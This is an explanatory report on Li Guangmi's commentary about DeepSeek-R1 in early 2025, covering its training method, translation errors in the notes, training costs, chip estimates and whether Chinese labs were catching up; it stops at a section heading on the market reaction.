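# Li Guangmi's commentary on DeepSeek-R1 and the reaction to it in early 2025

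## Who Li Guangmi is, what DeepSeek released, and where the commentary is recorded

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor and the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing firm that buys stakes in large technology companies and publishes research on artificial intelligence. On 26 January 2025 he held a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that had released its R1 model six days earlier. Shixiang's staff wrote up the discussion, and Tencent News published the write-up ("the notes") the next morning. Shortly afterwards Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), Shixiang's research publication, ran a ten-point article on the same subject ("the essay"). These two texts contain most of the recorded views of Li's circle on DeepSeek that winter.

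Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money with the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and by January 2025 it had taken no outside funding, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*, a survey of Chinese reactions in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They add that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the price war that DeepSeek's V2 model set off in May 2024, when Alibaba's cloud division cut some of its prices by as much as 97%, according to DW.

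### Li, Shixiang and their interests

Li joined the China arm of the venture capital firm Sequoia after graduating in 2015 and founded Shixiang in late 2019, according to an investor-database profile, F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*. Schneider and colleagues call Shixiang a venture capital firm spun out of Sequoia China, but according to the profile, it buys shares in companies that are already large, often from existing holders, with money from Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs. The profile lists holdings including ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), SpaceX and Epic Games.

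The research is more visible than the investing. According to its podcast page, Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) published nearly 200 long research pieces over three years. The page also carries four conversations from 2024 between Li and Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business journalist at Tencent News who earlier worked for the magazine *Caijing* and has her own interview podcast. They met roughly once a quarter to discuss the state of AI models. In the last conversation, which they recorded about two weeks before OpenAI released its model o1 in September 2024, they guessed that reinforcement learning, a training method explained below, would be the next source of progress. The episode's blurb presents o1 as proof that they were right. So Li had a public position to defend when R1 appeared, and R1 seemed to support it.

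He also had money at stake, though not in DeepSeek, which had no outside shareholders at the time. In June 2024 Shixiang launched the AGIX index, a basket of about 50 listed companies in AI hardware, infrastructure and applications. This gave the firm a reason to favour the view, expressed in the notes, that a fall in AI shares would pass. F4 Fund also lists ByteDance among Shixiang's holdings, without a purchase date, and a participant in the discussion praised ByteDance's research culture alongside DeepSeek's. These interests do not make the judgments wrong, but they are relevant to assessing them.

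Shixiang has had a direct financial interest in DeepSeek since 2026. Citing investors, Ke (可, 2026) reported that June in *DeepSeek或已敲定500亿元首轮融资* that Shixiang put about RMB 1.5 billion into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which totaled about RMB 50 billion. Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* that company filings in November showed a Shixiang-linked entity holding about 3.35% of the partnership through which investors joined the second round. Tencent's 9.57% reportedly represents about RMB 10 billion, so Shixiang's share would be about RMB 3.5 billion. Anything Li or his firm has published about DeepSeek since mid-2026 therefore comes from an investor in the company.

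### What DeepSeek released

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next fragment, usually a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to raise the probability of the fragment that came next in the text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but tends to continue a question instead of answering it.

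The argument over R1 involves two kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the developer collects example prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers. In RL, the model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that scored well. For a mathematics problem, the checker can simply compare the final number with the right one; for code, it can run a set of tests. RL can therefore work without anyone writing good answers, as long as there is a reliable way to recognise them. Distillation, which comes up often in the notes, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is often done through SFT.

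A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing power per question. DeepLearning.AI's article *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* notes that OpenAI's o1 pioneered the use of reinforcement learning (RL) to improve these chains. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on its general-purpose model, V3. It trained R1 in several stages that combined RL with other methods, and trained a sister model, R1-Zero, to reason by RL alone.

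DeepSeek also gave the models away, and according to DW, R1's licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. The full model has 671 billion parameters, and the company also released smaller versions, the smallest of which runs on a laptop. DeepSeek published the weights and a technical report but not the training data, so "open weights" is more exact than "open source", the term nearly everyone used at the time. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source for software, set out a stricter standard for AI in October 2024. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), a Chinese policy bulletin, summarises that standard as requiring developers to publish the complete code and the parameters and to be transparent about the training data.

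### The order of events

The dates matter, because the notes and the essay fall on either side of a stock-market shock.

- **26 December 2024.** DeepSeek releases V3 with open weights, as Xinmin Weekly (2025) records, and reports a strikingly low training cost.
- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **21 January.** OpenAI, SoftBank and partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States.
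- **24 January.** DeepSeek becomes a talking point among American investors. According to the notes, the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC fall that day even though Meta's chief executive has raised expectations for the company's capital spending.
- **26 January.** Li's discussion takes place, on a Sunday afternoon in Beijing.
- **27 January, 06:16.** Tencent News publishes the notes.
- **27 January, New York trading hours.** AI-related shares sell off, and Nvidia loses nearly 17%, by the account in Xinmin Weekly.
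- **February.** The essay appears, probably before the end of the month.

If the time stamp on the notes is Beijing time, they were online about sixteen hours before Wall Street opened, so the participants' remarks on the stock market (short-term pressure on prices, an intact long-term story) were not a reaction to the crash. Readers who saw them in translation a day or two later might have thought they were. The remarks were not quite a forecast either, since chip shares had already fallen on Friday. The essay was written after the crash and discusses it. It also places the Stargate news before R1, when R1 actually came a day earlier, but its contrast between Stargate's budget and DeepSeek's efficiency still holds.

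### The notes as evidence

The notes run to 86 short points under thirteen headings, from DeepSeek's organisation and training methods to chip demand and open source. The fullest copy is *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (Cosmia Nebula, 2025), posted on 30 January, which has an English version with the Chinese original underneath. Zhang, who has the byline on the original, states there that Shixiang's team compiled the summary and that she edited it lightly. She adds that the discussion was a private technical exchange and does not represent the position of any particular person or institution, and the text ends with a warning not to treat it as a basis for investment. Many English readers read the notes in a translation by Schneider and colleagues, who left these statements out.

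The notes from the DeepSeek session don't name the speakers, so readers can't tell whether a point came from a researcher who has trained such models or a fund manager repeating what he heard. One point begins with how "we" choose teams when investing, so it came from an investor, who may or may not have been Li. Overseas Unicorn had held a similar session in March 2023 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and released an edited recording and a list of the speakers, which included Li.

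The size of the group is uncertain. The Chinese text refers to "dozens" (数十位) of leading researchers, investors and practitioners. Another translation, by The Low Down, gives "more than 10 people" and describes the discussion as offline. Others may have joined remotely, or the introduction may have overstated the number.

The notes also show that several people were talking. One participant calls Stargate's $500 billion a lifeline that OpenAI has thrown itself, while another, a few points later, finds the sum reasonable for a company exploring the frontier. One says the great shock of R1 is that reasoning no longer needs SFT, but two points later R1 is described as "in essence" a product of SFT. Some of the material is openly second-hand, such as the story that Liang labels training data himself. The notes are good evidence of which ideas were circulating among informed people in Beijing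 that weekend, but they are weaker evidence for facts about DeepSeek and do not establish what Li himself believed.

The English versions add errors of their own. Schneider and colleagues translated most of the text by hand and the technical middle by machine. Cosmia Nebula retranslated that middle and copied the rest, mistakes included. Several of these change the meaning:

| Subject | English in Schneider and colleagues | Sense of the Chinese |
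|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reputation | "first to release the reproducible MoE, o1, etc." | first to publish its reproductions of MoE (a design that runs only part of the network for each fragment of text), o1 and so on |
| Long inputs | "20K" | 10K |
| Liang's ambition | DeepSeek "does not care about the model" | DeepSeek does not care what form the product takes |
| How R1 uses computing power | "from deep processing to parallelization" | from exploring in parallel to exploring in series |
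| Long-run effect on computing power | "questions about computing power will remain" | there will be no long-run effect on computing power |
| China's distance from the US | 3 to 9 months, "in some areas, even shorter" | 3 to 9 months, and in some respects China is even stronger |

The line on long-run computing power is the most consequential, because Schneider and colleagues quote their English version of it in their introduction as a core conclusion of the meeting. The speaker predicted in Chinese that DeepSeek would not reduce the need for chips, but the English leaves the question open. The English accurately conveys the next sentence, which says that demand is strong and everybody is short of computing power.

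The word 推理 can also cause mistranslations, because it means either reasoning or inference (the running of a finished model). The Low Down has participants saying that SFT is unnecessary "at the inference stage", which makes little sense because SFT is a form of training. They meant reasoning tasks. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* translates both this and the parallel and serial exploration correctly, but omits Li's name. Where the versions disagree, this report follows the Chinese text.

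### The essay as evidence

The essay is more coherent, with one voice and an argument that moves from DeepSeek's standing among its rivals to where the next breakthrough might come from. Its Chinese title, 对 DeepSeek 和智能下半场的几条判断, means "Several judgments on DeepSeek and the second half of intelligence". Overseas Unicorn lists it as further reading for a later podcast episode, which confirms that the essay came from Overseas Unicorn. There are two rough English versions. The one on the website Coinlive credits only Overseas Unicorns. The other, *Insights on DeepSeek and the New Era of AI*, is on the blog of FiberMall, a networking-equipment vendor, and omits the opening sentence, in which the writer says "we" have been talking about the second half of AI since the third quarter of 2024.

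That sentence is the best clue to authorship, but it leaves Li's authorship plausible and unconfirmed. The phrase "the second half of AGI" fits Li because it appears in the title of his September 2024 episode with Zhang. It would fit a colleague just as well. Shixiang has a co-founder who started Overseas Unicorn and a research lead who specialises in AI, and either could have used "I" and "we" in the same way.

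The essay's date has to be inferred from its contents, which point to the second or third week of February, after the first panic had passed. The writer mentions OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out on 31 January, and higher spending guidance from Amazon, which reported its results on 6 February. The writer is still waiting for Anthropic's next model, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. The writer also describes the essay as a summary of half a month's thinking.

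The record of Li's views in his own voice has a gap in early 2025, when it would be most useful. Overseas Unicorn's podcast feed has no episode dated between September 2024 and June 2025. Four episodes went up together on 12 June 2025, and some may be older recordings. One is about the race to overtake Google, and another is about the main line of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area). In a third, Li interviews the AI scientist Zhang Xiangyu about models that handle images as well as text. Also in June 2025, Li gave a talk with predictions for the year's language models at an event held by HongShan, formerly Sequoia China.

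## Did R1 show that Chinese labs could lead, or that they could catch up?

The writer for Overseas Unicorns thinks R1 showed a Chinese lab catching up. The writer puts DeepSeek ahead of Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known American open-weight family, but far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the writer's view, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was very capable, cheaper than DeepSeek's models and able to handle more than text, and it drew less attention only because Google didn't release the weights. The writer also doubts that anyone can overtake the leaders while everybody builds on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models.

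According to the essay, DeepSeek also didn't invent a new paradigm. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned much better than earlier models, and OpenAI credited RL but kept its method private. DeepSeek was the first to publish a way to get similar results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler method than many people had guessed, which combines a strong base model, a program that checks final answers, and a great deal of RL. DeepSeek's researchers had also tried a reward model that grades each step of the reasoning, and a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but gave up on both. OpenAI may have trained o1 differently, but other labs could copy DeepSeek's method.

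Some participants in Li's discussion were more optimistic. According to the notes, outsiders had thought China was two years behind, when the actual gap was three to nine months. The notes give no basis for this estimate. The release dates are consistent with it, since R1 came four months after the first version of o1, although OpenAI had by then announced a stronger successor, o3.

According to the notes, reasoning was easier to catch up on than long texts or images, because the architecture of reasoning models had changed little and the tasks were not especially hard. DeepSeek's own results support this. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%), and on a code-editing test (53.3% to 61.7%). One participant says that China was still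 reproducing known solutions, and that the next gap would depend on which lab came up with the next idea as important as reasoning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3's base model. It used a template to prompt the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program checked the answer, and the model received one reward for being correct and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers, regardless of how it reasoned.

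Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at every question. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

The algorithm that turns rewards into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

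advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the text of the four correct attempts more likely and that of the other twelve less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. PPO, an older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that network.

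If only one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. How often this happens depends on how good the model already is. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries gets at least one right in about 15% of groups of 16, but one that solves it once in ten thousand tries does so in only 0.16%.

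A participant says in the notes that GRPO needs a base model that is already smart. DeepSeek found the same thing. Its early runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and it saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

R1-Zero had weaknesses. It mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of reasoning, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes scores for the intermediate versions:

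| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone on V3's base model | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1, stage 2 | RL, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT of the base model again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
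| R1, final | RL for both reasoning and general helpfulness | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The examples for stage 1 came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept solutions that were correct and readable, and V3 and human annotators reworked them into a more natural style. For stage 3, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the stage 2 model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, then went back to the base model and trained it on the whole set.

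The notes do not clearly distinguish R1 from R1-Zero. One participant's claim that reasoning no longer needs SFT is true of R1-Zero, but R1 went through SFT twice. Another point mentions only the SFT in the third stage. The notes also describe R1 as learning from the output of a model trained with human feedback, but that model's rewards came from automatic checks.

The claim about SFT still holds up well for mathematics. R1-Zero came within two points of R1 on AIME and beat it on a Chinese olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%. But it trailed R1 by 50.0% to 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, so the later training stages improved the model's programming as well as its prose.

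### Did RL extend what the model could solve?

One participant in the notes argues that RL only made R1 choose its answers more accurately and did not extend the boundary of intelligence. The participant compares R1 with "consensus 32", in which a model answers a question 32 times and the most common answer is chosen, and argues that R1 uses a similar amount of computing power on one long chain of reasoning instead of many short ones.

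The comparison is weak if taken literally. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, GPT-4o, a model without this kind of reasoning, solved 9.3% of AIME 2024 on a single try and 13.4% with a vote over 64 tries, while R1 solved 79.8% on a single try. But a vote finds the right answer only when that answer is already the most common one, so a model might reach it once in 64 tries and the vote would still give the wrong answer.

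A better test is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt, the RL versions scored higher, sometimes by nearly 30 points. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts.

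Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one benchmark, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL version did so for 23. They concluded that current RL methods make a model reason well more often but don't teach it new kinds of reasoning, while distillation from a stronger model can.

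*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, a 2026 paper, supports the opposing view and is a direct reply to that conclusion. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order of difficulty, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why this could help. The model learns nothing from a problem it gets wrong in all 16 attempts, but after training on easier ones it may solve that problem once and can then learn from it. Yue and colleagues themselves limit their finding to current methods and expect longer training and better exploration to do more.

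The participant was probably right about RL as most labs practised it in early 2025. The claim is less certain for R1, because the base models in the main mathematics experiments had 7 to 32 billion parameters, while V3, R1's base model, has 671 billion. But DeepSeek itself gave a similar description, saying that the base model could already generate plausible solutions and that RL identified and strengthened the good ones. This is still a large practical gain, since most users ask a question once and can't check 64 answers.

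### Where did the base model's ability come from?

If RL mostly brings out abilities a base model already has, it matters more where those abilities came from. The Overseas Unicorns writer leaves that question open for R1. The result would be remarkable if DeepSeek had pretrained from scratch without distilled reasoning data, but less so if it had used large amounts of such data, because R1's basic intelligence would then come from the leading labs. A participant in the discussion was sceptical that DeepSeek had done without such data, and did not believe that ordinary internet text could produce R1-Zero's behaviour without "annealing", a last phase of pretraining on carefully chosen data.

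After the essay appeared, DeepSeek answered both in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It states that V3's base model learned only from web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the final phase of pretraining.

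As a control, the company also took Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and trained it with RL for about 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So RL can improve reasoning in a model that wasn't trained on o1's output. The experiment doesn't rule out help from older OpenAI models, and 22.3% is far below R1's score.

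Another of DeepSeek's experiments shows why the doubt was reasonable. A Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 when trained with RL alone, and 72.6% when trained instead with SFT on R1's outputs. If R1's outputs could improve another model this much, a stronger American model's outputs could in principle have improved DeepSeek's models too.

In September 2026 three US security agencies made a much broader accusation, that six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had engaged in "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). An American official told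 Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. The Chinese defence therefore only partly addresses the dispute, which is about whose model the companies used and on what terms. But the American accusation doesn't resolve the essay's doubt, because DeepSeek could have distilled American models on a large scale by 2026 and still have pretrained V3 in 2024 as it describes. V3's training data would settle the question, but DeepSeek has not published it.

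### The team and its culture

Participants in the discussion attributed DeepSeek's success mainly to its people and how they worked together. One investor says in the notes that investors usually look for the most accomplished talent, but DeepSeek had mostly hired bright young graduates of Chinese universities, who improved together. Losing one or two of them to a rival would probably not do much damage. Participants thought the research culture resembled ByteDance's and depended on steady funding, which DeepSeek had because of its founder's hedge fund.

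Other accounts support the description. Schneider and colleagues report that DeepSeek preferred candidates born around 1998 with no more than five years' experience, and that other Chinese AI labs hired in much the same way. Youth alone can't explain why DeepSeek did better than those labs. In *deepseek大模型生态报告* (2025), the Chinese research institute CCID profiled seven team members, including Liang, and five of the seven had been at Peking University. In a 2024 interview that DW cites, Liang contrasted DeepSeek's loose management with the high costs and top-down style of China's technology giants.

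The prediction about poaching has some support. The revised R1 paper marks five authors as having left the company, including Luo Fuli, the first person on CCID's list. None of the 18 core contributors is among the five.

The writer ends the essay by saying that DeepSeek's rise had increased their confidence in Chinese AI talent. R1 justifies that confidence as far as research and engineering skill goes. DeepSeek's researchers devised GRPO and showed publicly that a model could learn long reasoning from rewards for correct answers alone. But leadership, by the higher standard in the notes, means choosing the direction that others follow, and OpenAI had done that in reasoning.

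### Had China drawn level, or had little changed?

Some of the Chinese press went further than Li's circle. Schneider and colleagues quote one headline in which experts declared that China's AI had caught up with America's. There was a serious case for this. Artificial Analysis' *2025年第一季度中国人工智能发展状况报告* (2025), a testing firm's report on Chinese AI, found that Chinese labs had largely closed the gap in intelligence during 2024 and had matched o1 within months. Several of them then released reasoning models early in 2025, so DeepSeek was not an exception. Artificial Analysis later reported that Chinese open-weight models had passed American ones in November 2024, when Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview overtook Llama. So the essay was right to put DeepSeek ahead of Llama, but Alibaba had overtaken Llama first.

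According to a Bank of China research note (2025), Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on major benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, shrank from 17.5% in 2023 to 0.3% in 2024. This is the most striking number in favour of parity, but it can mislead because strong models score close together on MMLU even when they differ elsewhere. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 is one point behind o1 on MMLU and 17 points behind on SimpleQA.

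TMTPost's *DeepSeek Falls Short of Shaking the De Facto U.S.-China AI Landscape* argues, by contrast, that R1 narrowed the gap without changing the overall picture. Its writer, who has worked in Silicon Valley for 40 years, lists the big advances since 2012, from image recognition and the Transformer to ChatGPT and reasoning, and finds that most came from the United States. The writer puts DeepSeek's share at about 5% and considers that impressive. In the writer's view, China also remained far behind in chips, and DeepSeek's success was partly luck because many teams were searching in different directions, so it did not mean that the next breakthrough would also be Chinese.

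This is a good argument against Chinese leadership, but a weaker one against the importance of R1. A lab that can reproduce the leader's best idea within months shortens any lead, even if it never has the idea first. "Catching up" describes this better than parity or business as usual. *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, a letter DeepLearning.AI published at the time, also concluded that China was catching up.

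Later assessments mostly agree. About a year after R1, a commentary reposted on the Chinese portal NetEase still placed the United States ahead in overall capability, with a meaningful lead in science and complex reasoning. China had gained ground quickly in 2024, but its progress in 2025 was uneven because American export controls limited its access to computing power.

American companies still held the top three places in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the firm's index in early December. These rankings cover only released models and don't measure the gap in time, so they can't confirm the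 estimate of three to nine months. They do match the essay's order, in which a Chinese lab led its open-weight rivals but trailed the same three American companies, though the Chinese lab is now Moonshot.

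## Did cheap training make heavy spending on chips unnecessary?

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips (GPUs) that train language models, lost 17% of its market value, or $589 billion. This was a one-day record for an American listed company, as Li Guojie (李, 2025) notes in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*. Li Guojie is a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a different person from Li Guangmi. Nvidia's shares fell because DeepSeek had reported a training cost of under $6 million for V3, which suggested to investors that American companies spending billions on chips had ordered far more than they needed.

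There was good evidence for part of this claim, that DeepSeek's training was cheap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours for training (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and DeepSeek used 2.788 million, about an eleventh as many. DeepSeek also used a worse chip, the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. It had published its methods, so other companies could make the same savings.

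Li Guojie argues more broadly that DeepSeek broke the belief that huge computing power is the only path to better AI. That belief rests on the "scaling laws" OpenAI described in 2020, under which models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and compute. Li Guojie points out that these laws are generalisations from a few years' experience, and that steady gains need exponentially growing inputs. By his figures, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 10 times the parameters, 24 times the GPUs and 70 times the total computation. He expects this scaling to stop at some point, as airliners stopped getting faster.

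But he doesn't go as far as the investors did. He sees no grounds for saying that scaling has already ended, and he expects running finished models to become the main source of demand for compute. One of his examples also supports the case for heavy spending. A Stanford team trained a reasoning model called s1 in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, for less than $50. But the team started from Alibaba's Qwen and distilled a Google model, so Alibaba and Google had already paid for most of what made s1 good.

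### What the $5.6 million covered

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gets its cost figure by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives chip numbers and running times for the reasoning models, which allow the same calculation:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
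| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3: total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero: RL (512 chips, about 198 hours) | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1: making the SFT data | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: training (512 chips, about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $0.08 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the $5.576 million is what the training would have cost on rented chips. The V3 technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen put the number of earlier experiments in the hundreds and called the usual comparison with American budgets unfair. He also said that the figure leaves out post-training, which is slightly wrong because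 it includes 5,000 GPU hours of post-training.

The figure is believable for what it does cover. V3's mixture-of-experts design (MoE) uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per fragment, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

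If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been 18 times as large. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to predict similar figures of 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and concludes that V3 follows the known scaling laws.

A participant in Li Guangmi's discussion also credited DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers (FP8) in its calculations, and said that American labs used 16-bit ones. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed, writing in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that leading American labs had trained in FP8 for some time.

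Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the original paper because the figure would have revealed a larger stock of chips. The later figures don't support this. R1 and R1-Zero used only 512 chips and together took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of what V3 took. The 147,000 GPU-hours exclude preliminary experiments with a smaller model.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

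According to the notes, the chief executive of Scale AI, an American data-labelling company, had said that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. A participant was certain this was wrong. The participant said public information pointed to 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia model, and perhaps 3,000 H800s from before the American export ban.

Five days later, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, but stressed that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. The count included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. Most of the rest were apparently H20s, a chip with much less computing power that Nvidia made for China, and DeepSeek had ordered more of them. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used some for trading. Patel and colleagues estimated that all the servers cost about $1.6 billion. They refer readers to their own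 firm's market model for details, so the estimate is hard to check.

The two estimates agree on the 10,000 A100s and differ on nearly everything else. DeepSeek's published training runs don't show which is right, because both V3 and R1 could have been trained on 3,000 H800s. But even 3,000 chips supply about 26 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's training took only 11% of that. So under either estimate, DeepSeek could have run many experiments beyond the $5.6 million training run. The $1.6 billion, however, overstates the cost of V3, since the servers last for years and do other work.

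### Why would a follower need less compute?

Participants in the discussion compared AI progress to a staircase. They said a pioneer has to train many models to find the next step, while a follower knows which approach worked and needs about a tenth of the compute. One participant added that a lab reproducing o1 knows what result it is aiming for and can check its progress. Another thought that a lab with 10,000 GPUs might not achieve much more in exploratory work than one with 1,000, but that 100 would be too few because each experiment would take too long.

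This mechanism makes sense, but the notes give no basis for the figure of a tenth. A follower that skips all the pioneer's failed experiments and repeats only the successful run would need a tenth of the compute only if the failures had used the other 90%. The notes contain no such breakdown for o1 or any other model.

Followers also benefit from general technical progress. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, or tenfold according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At those rates, the four months between o1 and R1 would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 or 2.2. Nine months, the longest gap in the notes, would cut it by a factor of 2.8 or 5.6. Even at Amodei's rate, a follower would have to be a full year behind to need a tenth of the compute because of general progress alone.

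The comparison with Llama would have been the obvious evidence to cite, since it gives a ratio of about eleven, but neither the notes nor the essay mentions it. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every fragment of text, while V3 uses 37 billion, about an eleventh as many. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so DeepSeek's saving over Meta came mostly from a different design, which Meta could have chosen too. A tenth is plausible as a rough figure for some models, but there is little reason to treat it as a rule.

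### Does the next advance need ten times as many chips?

One participant says in the notes that R1 doesn't mean future training will be cheaper, because exploring the frontier still takes a lot of time and labour. The essay's writer goes further, arguing that DeepSeek's open release put everyone on the same level and that the next round of exploration will need at least ten times as many GPUs. If researchers everywhere are equally good, the lab with more chips can run more experiments, so labs are again competing on compute.

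The first step is only partly right. DeepSeek kept its training data private, and according to the notes, techniques that save money on a cluster of 2,000 GPUs may not work on one of 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more.

The writer gives no basis for the second tenfold figure either, and past models offer mixed evidence for it. Li Guojie's figures for GPT-4 suggest that a new generation can take far more than ten times the compute of the last. But the RL that turned V3 into a leading reasoning model added only about 5% to the compute. DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which presumably spent more to find the method. Patel and colleagues think reasoning was cheap to improve at first because the approach was new, and they expected matching the leaders to take longer as labs scaled it up.

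The weakest part is the assumption of equal talent, which the writer does present as an assumption. Elsewhere, the writer calls talented researchers the most valuable resource when nobody knows which technology will win. The writer also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have 10 to 30 times the resources, and that a model 30–50% better might not be enough to save their position. If so much extra compute gives them so small an advantage, compute can't be the only thing that matters in the competition.

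A better argument for the essay's conclusion does not depend on the tenfold figure. A lab that halves the cost of training can train a larger model, or run twice as many experiments, on the chips it already has. The writer expected Meta to benefit from DeepSeek's work in this way. Patel and colleagues report that Amodei similarly thinks companies quickly put any savings into bigger models because the economic value of better models is so high.

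### Why was the reaction so strong, and did the market forecast hold up?
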